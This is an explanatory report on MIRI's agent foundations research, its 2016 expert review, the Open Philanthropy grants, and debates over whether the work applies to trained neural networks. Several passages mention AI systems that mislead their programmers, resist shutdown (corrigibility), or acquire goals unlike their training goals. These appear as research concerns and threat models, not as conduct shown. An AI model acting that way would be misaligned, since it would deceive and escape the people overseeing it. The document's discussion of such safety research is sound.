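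The first participant thought the important question was how a real AI would fall short of the ideal. Some shortcomings would create new dangers, but others might be useful, since an AI whose goals are not fixed may be easier to correct. Soares later argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will be under pressure to fix the irrational parts of its own reasoning, so a safety measure that depends on irrationality may not last. This dispute is about how an advanced AI would behave, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on why MIRI wrote its papers.

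### Contempt for experiment

The same participant said MIRI was not interested in solutions such as kill switches, corrigibility and better "boxing" (confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel). This was plainly wrong about at least corrigibility, because MIRI researchers had written *Corrigibility*, which used a shutdown button as its main example.

The charge that MIRI despised experiments came up again over *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited transcript of an online chat in early September 2021. Yudkowsky had said that most work on AI alignment seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, wrote an angry reply that year. He complained, among other things, that anyone who wanted to discuss alignment with machine-learning researchers first had to explain that they did not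 share MIRI's "contempt with experimental work".

Bensinger called this obviously false. Soares had written in 2015 that testing was "essential, but not sufficient", so anyone who thought MIRI rejected testing was misreading it. But Shimi was complaining about which research MIRI respected, and there he had a better case. Bensinger conceded that MIRI was "super not into most ML alignment work" and had once put almost all its research effort into its mathematical programme and closely related work. Another participant recalled that MIRI had started a machine learning agenda and then given it a lower priority, and that the people working on it had left. This participant was not surprised that someone could honestly believe what Shimi had written.

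Shimi said afterwards that, with slight qualifications, he really had believed it. He changed his mind on one point. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other researchers' work was worthless and that they were only pretending to care about alignment. He now thought Yudkowsky meant that even interesting work was not bringing the field much closer to a solution. Shimi still disagreed with much of that, but he no longer attributed contempt to someone who was expressing despair.

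### Where the confusion came from

Many readers had to guess why the papers existed. Soares remembered *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* as a paper that "strips out the AI motivation entirely". That was a slight exaggeration, since the paper uses self-updating programs as its motivating example. Still, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers found only brief allusions to safety in it. Another adviser speculated that MIRI cared about uncertainty in mathematics because self-modifying agents would sooner or later rewrite themselves to fit the correct theory of reasoning, so it would be safer to start with agents that already fitted it. Soares thought this was plausible but said it was not high on his list of concerns.

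MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because mathematicians could work on a well-defined problem without accepting any claims about the future of AI. But this also meant a reader could follow every step of a paper and still not know what it was for. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* described its draft as suitable for "mathematicians or the highly mathematically literate", so fewer people could check a second-hand account of it.

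Much of the missing explanation had never been published. According to MIRI's transcript of October 2013, Karnofsky admitted that he often told Steinhardt and Amodei that MIRI's strategy was bad, then said, "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." In the forum debate earlier that year, Yudkowsky had defended the strategy by saying that he had an analysis of the problem, and one reader asked whether it was public. Sometimes MIRI withheld material deliberately, deciding case by case whether publishing a result would be dangerous. But Soares also found the reasoning hard to put into words. In his comments on the 2016 reviews, three years after Karnofsky's remark, he promised several times to explain it in later posts and wrote that "inchoate mathematical intuitions" were very difficult to pass on. Open Philanthropy's staff had needed long conversations with MIRI to understand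 its choice of problems.

The word "proof" also caused confusion, because in everyday English, proving that a machine is safe settles the matter. MIRI had explained that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, but people who saw a phrase such as "provably friendly AI" in a forum post had probably not read that explanation.

Computer scientists were suspicious for a different reason. They tell their students to write code, because trying to program an idea soon shows whether it means anything. *unbounded analysis* acknowledges that they may wonder whether someone who avoids code is unwilling or unable to do that kind of work. Their suspicion has some basis, since researchers sometimes present a method that needs impossible amounts of computing as a nearly complete solution with only the drudgery left to do. The cryptography assistant in the 2013 debate had seen a theorem from a major journal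 turn out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

One reviewer in 2016 liked the general area but said that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that they deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the field's established methods, hoping that some deep problems are not especially hard and have just been a poor fit for those methods. That is a reasonable strategy for a small group, but reviewers trained in those methods were almost certain to find the results odd.

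How odd readers found the work also depended on how far away they thought safe AI was. Yudkowsky compared MIRI's work to calculating how a cannonball could orbit a perfectly round Earth without air. Readers who think nobody yet has the mathematics for a Moon landing will see the point of this, but those who expect existing vehicles to get there after one or two adjustments will not. This source of distrust was a disagreement about the state of AI, so more explanation from MIRI would not have removed it.

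Steinhardt thought culture was a bigger obstacle than the length of the argument. MIRI (2014) summarised a conversation from that January in which he told Muehlhauser how he would present the problem to other researchers. He would begin with the harm that badly engineered systems do, point out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and conclude that researchers need to learn how to prevent unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar argument, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited about that framing.

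The institute's past also affected how people read its later work. Those who had followed it since 2001 had seen it set out to build an AI, and they would not have learned from a paper full of theorems that the plan had changed.

The work's tone made a charitable reading less likely. In 2013 Yudkowsky told his critics that most people who proposed safety ideas were living in a "verbal-English fantasy world", and he called people who would try to repair an AI after an alarm "meddling dabblers". By 2021 Shimi believed that this attitude had kept many machine-learning researchers away from alignment for years. He based this on his own experience and what others had told him, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bensinger replied that researchers should be free to say that their field is in a bad state. They should, but if their own best-known papers are mathematical, newcomers may well conclude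 that mathematics is the only work worth doing. Shimi had mentored three people who thought they needed far more advanced mathematics before they could contribute anything, and he had to persuade them that most of the work did not require it.

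## What did expert reviewers conclude in 2016?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked twelve experts to read some of MIRI's recent work closely. It was considering a grant that would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and its staff had found the work unusually hard to assess. The experts mostly thought the papers were technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy's own advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would do much to make advanced AI safe.

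The reviewers made two separate complaints about MIRI's work, usually about different papers. They said MIRI had proved difficult results about problems that hardly mattered, and had made little progress on problems that did.

### Who read what

The review covered five results from the previous eighteen months that MIRI considered noteworthy. Three were finished papers that earlier sections describe: *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The other two were Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors* and the work on logical induction, which was not yet published.

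Open Philanthropy influenced the selection by asking MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next hire might contribute. It also preferred recent papers because Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped write the older ones.

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Olah, and each of the four written papers was read by two of them. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It assigned two of them to each written paper except the HOL paper, which got one because so few people had the right background. That makes seven reviews from eight people, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano instead wrote reviews based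 on a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme and how it might make AI safer. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

The advisers knew MIRI well, which helped them understand the papers but made them less independent. Christiano had collaborated with its researchers. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy in October 2013, as had Karnofsky, one of the three people whose judgements the funder's report mainly reflects. The outside academics probably had fewer fixed opinions, but they knew less about the papers' purpose.

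Open Philanthropy published all five outside reviews of the finished papers and four of the six by its advisers, without naming the reviewers. One adviser had not given permission to publish. The funder did not publish the reviews of Kosoy's draft or of logical induction, so outsiders can check only about half of the evidence behind its verdict.

### A hard paper on a doubtful problem

The HOL paper got the best reception. In the reviews Open Philanthropy published, the outside reviewer called it an important milestone and "exceptionally well-written". The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, because it requires knowledge of advanced mathematical logic and skill in building software. Someone with that background could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but planning the project had required some real conceptual leaps.

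Specialists already knew that assuming the existence of very large infinite sets could help a logic prove that its own theorems are true. The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with connecting this to self-updating software and with building the first working implementation of multiple levels of such proofs in a general-purpose logic.

Having few qualified people shows that a skill is rare, but it doesn't show that the result matters. The reviewer said that even committed users of proof software generally avoid this subject. Universities could train a few more qualified people each year, the reviewer added, but they mostly train students in more fashionable subjects.

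One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser doubted that advanced AI would reason mainly by proving theorems. They expected any AI that did to arrive much later, which would make the problem less urgent, and thought there were probably easier ways around it.

The other adviser was also sceptical about the problem but rated the work "fairly typical" of AI safety research. This adviser thought that most such research helps only if AI develops in a particular way, and that MIRI's assumptions were moderately less plausible than those behind some other projects but, if true, made the case for the work considerably stronger.

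### Two easier papers

The first outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* thought the paper was clear and its theorems apparently correct, but did not find the results particularly interesting. One condition concerns lists in which each claim implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason for a real decision-maker to care about such lists. The reviewer also considered someone who has to act soon and so uses an early estimate. Nothing in the paper shows how close that estimate is to the final probability, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no general method could work it out. The reviewer also found it unclear whether the final probability would be useful for anything if the axioms leave a claim undecided.

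The second outside reviewer wanted to see natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible odds and earlier methods do not. In his reply, Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave the axioms of arithmetic as a case where some earlier methods fail.

One adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* was better written than most conference papers but suggested studying a real system instead. AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a leading Go player, estimates its chance of winning from a given position. If it can reach a winning position with its next move, it should also rate its current position as winning. This resembles the requirement that odds should respect logical implication. The adviser expected that researchers could easily prove stronger results about such a program than MIRI had proved about reasoning in general.

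The adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning, a newer version of Q-learning. The original tends to overestimate how well things will go, because the action that looks best is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. Double Q-learning corrects this and had improved the performance of modern systems. Soares thought this was a good focus for research, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help. His answer explains why MIRI worked on something else, but it doesn't show that MIRI's work was useful.

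*Asymptotic Convergence* received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review, including its point that the algorithm was easy to find.

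The two outside reviewers disagreed about whether the subject was new. One listed several earlier papers on delayed feedback and said MIRI had described some of them incorrectly. The other knew of no other paper on delays without an upper limit. Both may be partly right, because the older theorem the first reviewer cited allows delays to keep growing, but only more slowly than elapsed time.

The first reviewer also asked why the paper had not considered a simple standard method that gives each forecaster less weight as its errors add up. Soares replied that the paper's coin-tossing example was designed to defeat that method. If he was right, the reviewer had missed the purpose of the example. But Soares did not directly answer the reviewer's broader complaint that it seemed almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited.

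### The gap in the proof

The same reviewer found several problems in a proof on which the paper's main theorem relied. EvOp compares two forecasters on spaced-out predictions, and the proof treats these tests as a series of bets. To show that luck will not keep a worse forecaster ahead for ever, Garrabrant and colleagues needed each bet to be fair given the record so far. But their definition of the record seemed to depend on the total number of tests, which could depend on later results, so the record might contain information about the future.

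For example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. A person who has seen two heads should give the third toss even odds. But if the record shows that the game continued after the third toss, the person knows that toss was heads, and an even-odds bet on it is no longer fair.

Another step took an upper limit on the chance of reaching a fixed score and applied it to a random score. This can fail because the random score may be the result itself, in which case the chance of reaching it is 100%, whatever the limit for fixed scores. Garrabrant and colleagues also assumed without proof that the record was a Markov chain, meaning that each entry depends on the past only through the entry before it.

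The reviewer concluded that "the validity of the results cannot be established" but suspected that somebody could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote an erratum confirming that the record at each step depends only on earlier results and that the record is a Markov chain. Soares said the team had added her clarifications to the online paper, which Garrabrant and colleagues last revised on 7 September 2016. He did not mention the random score, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix.

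Nobody in the exchange claimed that the theorem was false, but the error was awkward for a group that mainly produced proofs. The other outside reviewer had independently complained of "hand-waving" in the same paper.

### The verdict on quality and relevance

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It considered the second conclusion especially tentative.

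Open Philanthropy's write-up summed up the discussion of progress by comparing the reviewed output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This judgement was harsh, but it covered only part of MIRI's work. Soares counted ten papers that MIRI had released on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

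One forum commenter called the comparison unfair because he would be delighted if a bright student, left alone with the problem of AI safety, came back with MIRI's results. He suspected that the reviewers had measured how hard the theorems were, while he valued the attempt to build a theory. One of the reviewers replied that several of them cared a lot about theory-building, and pointed to the objections about whether the definitions in *Inductive Coherence* fitted its stated problem. The reviews support this reply. But objecting to one paper's definitions doesn't settle whether someone should look for better ones.

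The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find, and some thought versions of the programme could be very valuable if researchers pursued them effectively. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* found uncertainty about mathematics very interesting and thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's approach to it. Systems that people understand better are probably safer, which the adviser considered a relatively good reason to do such research. The paper received a low rating because its technical contribution was small. The advisers who reviewed the HOL paper, by contrast, respected the achievement but doubted that the problem was worth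 working on.

This adviser also disagreed with MIRI about method, and would have done so even if every proof were perfect. In the adviser's view, MIRI tried very hard to give a reasoner the right set of possible models of the world. The adviser preferred to assume that designers will get something wrong, and to look for systems that can cope with such mistakes.

### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date.

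The funder's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so the funder's assessment might be wrong, and if MIRI turned out to be right, conventional sources were still unlikely to support it. The funder also wanted more people working on AI safety and a wider range of approaches, and it hoped for better results from MIRI's new machine-learning agenda. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's at length as early as 2001. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

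Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Another of its concerns was that only Taylor, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

### Forecasting a lukewarm reception

Before the reviews began, Beckstead, the programme officer in charge of the grant investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities for "bad", "meh" and "good" responses, but warned that he had not thought about them very hard. The table compares his forecasts with the results, which are described in words because most reviewers did not use his scale.

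| Result | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / middling / good) | Outside reviewers' view | Forecast for advisers on importance for AI risk (bad / middling / good) | Advisers' published view of its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One uninterested, one "not extremely impressed" | 45% / 35% / 20% | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
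| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two unfavourable | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | One favourable | 55% / 30% / 15% | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed (unpublished) | Similar to *Inductive Coherence* | Unpublished |
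| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | Over 40% good | Not in the review | None given | Not in the review |

Soares was right about the general reception. He also predicted that readers would criticise *Asymptotic Convergence* for ignoring standard simplifications, and an adviser did ask why its proof was more complicated than the usual approach. But he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good response from outsiders, and he wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws. Each paper had only one or two outside reviews, which is too few to tell whether his percentages were well judged.

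The forecast shows that Soares understood how MIRI's work looked to other people and did not invent his explanation after seeing bad reviews. It does not show that the work was good. MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about how much progress it had made.

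Suppose someone starts with even odds that the work is valuable, and that valuable work of this kind would get lukewarm reviews 80% of the time and poor work 90% of the time. Lukewarm reviews should then lower the chance that the work is valuable only from 50% to about 47%. If experts are better at recognising valuable work, and would give it lukewarm reviews only half the time, the chance falls to about 36%. An outsider cannot use Soares's forecast to judge which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, because someone who privately thought the papers were weak would have predicted the same reception.

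Dewey's 100 hours were a better test, since he had the long discussions that MIRI thought necessary and the funder still found the case unconvincing. Soares said he was surprised by how large a gap remained, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and knew the field well. Soares took much of the blame. Dewey had asked what would go wrong with an AI if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer instead of explaining that MIRI mostly did not choose problems that way. When Dewey wrote up what he had learned so far, Soares found many points that Dewey had understood quite differently from how Soares meant them.

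Some evidence also favored MIRI. Open Philanthropy observed that Christiano had thought about relevant topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply. His earlier collaboration with MIRI could also have made him more sympathetic, a risk Open Philanthropy had tried to limit when it selected the papers.

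### Did MIRI send the wrong papers?

One critic in the forum discussion that followed did not understand why MIRI had submitted work it expected to be unimpressive. Since outsiders already doubted the quality of MIRI's technical work, he would have sent whatever academics were most likely to admire. He thought MIRI was either working on the wrong problems or not producing much good research. He argued that if someone as well prepared as Dewey could not see the work's value after so much effort, blaming doubts on a lack of understanding made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

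Soares replied that Open Philanthropy had asked for MIRI's most important results, not its most impressive papers. MIRI had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result because it was interested in the clash between their methods. Recognising that clash had helped lead to logical induction. In the review, experts judged the two papers separately. Soares admitted that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, but he thought Garrabrant's real achievement had been to identify the two abilities and see that the obvious ways of getting them were incompatible.

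MIRI had also submitted its work on the grain of truth problem, which concerns agents learning to play well against others like themselves. Soares expected outsiders to like it better than any of the written papers in the review. According to Soares, Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. This may have been because Christiano had co-written the paper on reflective oracles that it builds on. Looking back, Soares said that if he had chosen papers for their technical impressiveness, he might have replaced the two weak ones with this one and Critch's paper on cooperation between programs with limited resources.

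He called the affair an honest misunderstanding. He had warned Beckstead that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He thought Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that outside reviewers would be poor judges of them, so it still gave considerable weight to what its own advisers said.

The selection of papers probably made MIRI's technical ability look worse than it was. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* had passed peer review at a selective conference, and outsiders had no chance to judge logical induction in the 2016 review. Better papers would have changed the verdict on relevance less than the verdict on ability, since the advisers admired the HOL paper and still doubted that its problem would arise in real AI.

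The critic also suspected that the published doubts were discouraging other donors. MIRI's autumn fundraiser raised $589,248 of its $750,000 target, though gifts in November and December made up the difference. That year, Dewey and Beckstead themselves listed MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

### The larger grant of 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to review MIRI in depth again after two years, and said it would then probably need to see a stronger case for the research or some other new benefit. But it acted sooner, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. This was $1.25 million a year, close to the annual sum it had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

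The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the funder did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and the funder had not previously found anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The funder had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

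The critic who had complained about the choice of papers had bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review would not rate MIRI's research more favourably. He conceded the bet, and the winner had him give the money to MIRI.

The new review was one reader's assessment of the quality of one result. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant on that basis alone, and that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had become more convinced of a weaker claim, that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a very large benefit while thinking that the research will probably come to nothing.

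When Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little. The later grants therefore do not show that it had come to agree with MIRI.

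## Did the mathematics bear on the AI that was actually built?

A reader can understand the papers and accept every theorem but still doubt that the work is relevant to the AI people really build. That AI consists mostly of neural networks, whose rules of reasoning nobody writes down. Developers start with an enormous set of adjustable numbers and use gradient descent to change them in many small steps, to reduce the network's errors on its training task. A theory of ideal reasoners might not help anyone understand the resulting network.

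### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an essay explaining why he thought MIRI's theory would probably not apply to real systems. The essay covered only highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's programme that deals with ideal agents.

Dewey began with the best case he could make for the work. Advanced AI will affect the world enormously, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying description of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they should develop that description first. This argument doesn't assume that an AI would fail in any particular way. Dewey compared the work to other basic science that began with a sense of confusion, such as Faraday's and Turing's, and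 he agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory.

Dewey gave only about a 25% chance that the finished theory would apply to advanced AI, and most of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the AI of 2017. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought a promising approach should already have produced some early results that were useful for the systems of the time. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. Even a true description might not help. One could perhaps describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as a rough version of the ideal predictor inside AIXI, and still learn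 nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work. The 2016 reviews had been mostly unenthusiastic, and he expected at least some outsiders to recognise good basic science even if its style was unfamiliar. MIRI's position outside universities could not fully explain the lack of support, because other topics it had proposed were doing better. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify human values, and Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

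Dewey himself gave an example of how a lack of supporters can mislead. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously studied it thought so, even though few philosophers in general supported it. But he had no comparable group of experts telling him that the work on ideal agents was good AI research.

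### Learning to reason from people

Third, Dewey thought it about 75% likely that an alternative, "learning to reason from humans", was more promising than the theory. This meant training a system directly to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. Such a system could reach a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed.

Dewey relied heavily on Christiano, who had argued that the system would not need to understand people perfectly, because even a vague understanding is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors", such as asking people what to do and not manipulating them. Dewey added that designers could train a system to notice unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting.

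He also argued that if a missing theory caused many unforeseen problems, some of them would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and alert researchers could then develop the theory. He accepted that this would not work for failures that appear only in very capable systems. He also accepted that learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more powerful than people, and that parts of MIRI's theory might turn out to be necessary.

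Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after taking the alternative into account. That was still enough for him to want some funding for the work, since few other people would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size.

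### MIRI's reply

Soares thought Dewey had summarised the case fairly well, but he did not want readers to conclude that every small mistake would be fatal. He expected any large program to contain trivial flaws, and he did not think an advanced AI had to be "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He thought that if a careful team's design had a serious flaw, the most likely result was that it would not work, or that the team could see it was unsafe but not know how to fix it.

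He was worried about early choices that look small and are hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. A program that misses the zero can run on into other parts of memory, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. The example shows that a small choice can do lasting harm, but programmers learned about that harm from experience and already knew the alternative, so it supports caution in general better than it supports new mathematics.

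Soares said that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple explanations. He preferred his earlier comparison with probability theory, and hoped a theory of uncertainty about mathematics would be as useful to machine-learning researchers as probability theory had been.

Dewey asked for examples of failures that the theory would prevent. MIRI answered that it had many kinds in mind, including systems that mislead their programmers, but that there was usually no simple match between a failure and an open problem. It expected a better general understanding of advanced systems to help with many failures at once. This may be true, but it gives a sceptic very little to check. That same year, Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, offered a defence that doesn't require settling whether MIRI was right. She argued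 that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so a field unsure which assumptions were right had a reason to keep the work going.

### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

In 2018 Ngo tried to identify the belief behind such disagreements and called it "realism about rationality". He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define an object's momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they have no simple equation for an organism's fitness because it depends on the whole body, all the genes and the surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy.

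Demski thought this misdescribed the people at MIRI. He put his own view closer to the fitness side, but did not think the choice mattered much. Biologists cannot write down an organism's fitness, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution, which explains similarities across all living things. Demski hoped for a comparable theory of agents.

Shah replied that theories of this kind have a limited range. An instruction to add two numbers is so reliable that programmers can ignore the machinery underneath and build on it, layer by layer, until they have a search engine. Understanding fitness lets people draw conclusions about closely related matters, for example that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, but Shah did not think anyone could stack many layers on top of it. Because MIRI's research was so far from ordinary machine learning, he thought it would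 need a more exact theory to make a difference.

Demski agreed that this was where they differed. He suggested that designers might not need exact predictions if they had the kind of argument used in computer security, which depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that an inexact theory of reasoning could not make anyone confident of them. Demski agreed with Shah that the theory would probably not be ready in time to affect real systems. He worked on it anyway because he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it, and because he thought he could contribute most to theory.

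Ngo later repeated his concern that MIRI seemed to be studying what happens as a reasoner approaches perfection, when perfect rationality might be a meaningless idea. He compared this to imagining organisms with unlimited offspring, which he was not sure would have helped anyone discover evolution, though he allowed that Thomas Malthus had arguably done something similar when he studied how populations grow. Demski partly agreed, and was already doing research that moved away from the ideal. But he pointed out that logical induction was about how reasoners with limited computing power improve, and he described the broader method as starting with an ideal and trying to "drag it down to Earth". Ngo thought this method would not get far if the ideal made no sense.

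Another commenter defended the search for a simple rule even if the first attempts were wrong. The commenter described a hypothetical dispute between early astronomers, in which one group insists that planets move in circles and another insists that no rule will ever fit. Planets follow ellipses, to a good approximation, so the first group had the wrong rule but was right to look for one. The analogy is a fair defense of the method, though it assumes that intelligence has a rule to find.

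Some years later, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He wanted people to treat even ethics and sociology much more like physics. His change of mind is interesting because he had argued the other side so clearly, but it is not evidence that anyone has found a theory that explains a neural network.

### A new start in 2017

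By the time of this debate, MIRI was putting most of its effort elsewhere. In 2017 it had begun new projects, which its *2018 Update* (2018) described in general terms. One aim was to find a new foundation for optimisation, the search for good solutions, that could do what gradient descent does but be transparent from the start. Another was to experiment with alignment problems that nobody had yet put into a computer. The researchers wrote software, much of it in Haskell, and wanted to hire engineers as well as mathematicians.

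MIRI presented its new projects as the old work from a new angle. They were still meant to make researchers less confused, and work on agent foundations continued alongside them, but they were also a response to trained systems. Gradient descent might produce a capable system with goals quite different from the one it was trained on, just as evolution selected our ancestors for how well they passed on their genes and produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. MIRI doubted that making existing systems more robust would help much, because it thought an advanced AI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align.

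It published no technical details, for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. It acknowledged that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work, which would not soon be able to sort pictures of cats from other pictures. Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

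In 2018, nobody on the new projects expected them to "die soon". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the projects had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep working mainly on them. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because they never saw the work. MIRI was spending over $7.4 million that year, about four times its 2016 budget.

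This announcement was also misread. One reader thought MIRI had stopped doing the kind of research it did before 2017, and someone at the institute explained that only the newer projects were being cut back. The theoretical work was still producing results. MIRI singled out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the real one. AIXI has this problem in a world that contains another AIXI.

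### From research to warnings

MIRI changed its main activity in 2023, after two years of looking for a better plan. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had proved more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance human minds, perhaps by copying brains into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

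One staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. They wanted more experiments and suggested that experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

MIRI then closed its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) said it had considered redirecting the team, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funds, before deciding to part ways. In the discussion that followed, a MIRI representative said the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it was good that the work existed. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and he invited readers to support his research with small donations.

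At the end of 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years and described its purpose as warning the world about the race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. MIRI still paid for a small amount of technical alignment research. It projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026 and listed $2.3 million of that as research, but this category also included most of its work on government policy.

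The book revived the question of whether MIRI's ideas applied to trained systems. Clara Collier, who reviewed it for *Asterisk Magazine*, wrote that AI had changed completely since 2008 and yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She argued that modern systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and that this might count against MIRI's conclusions. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how people built the AI. He said the argument was that alignment would be hard even if designers understood every part of the machine, and he thought a machine nobody understands would be worse. A critic in the same discussion objected that nobody can show that all imaginable kinds of advanced AI are dangerous without saying something about how they work.

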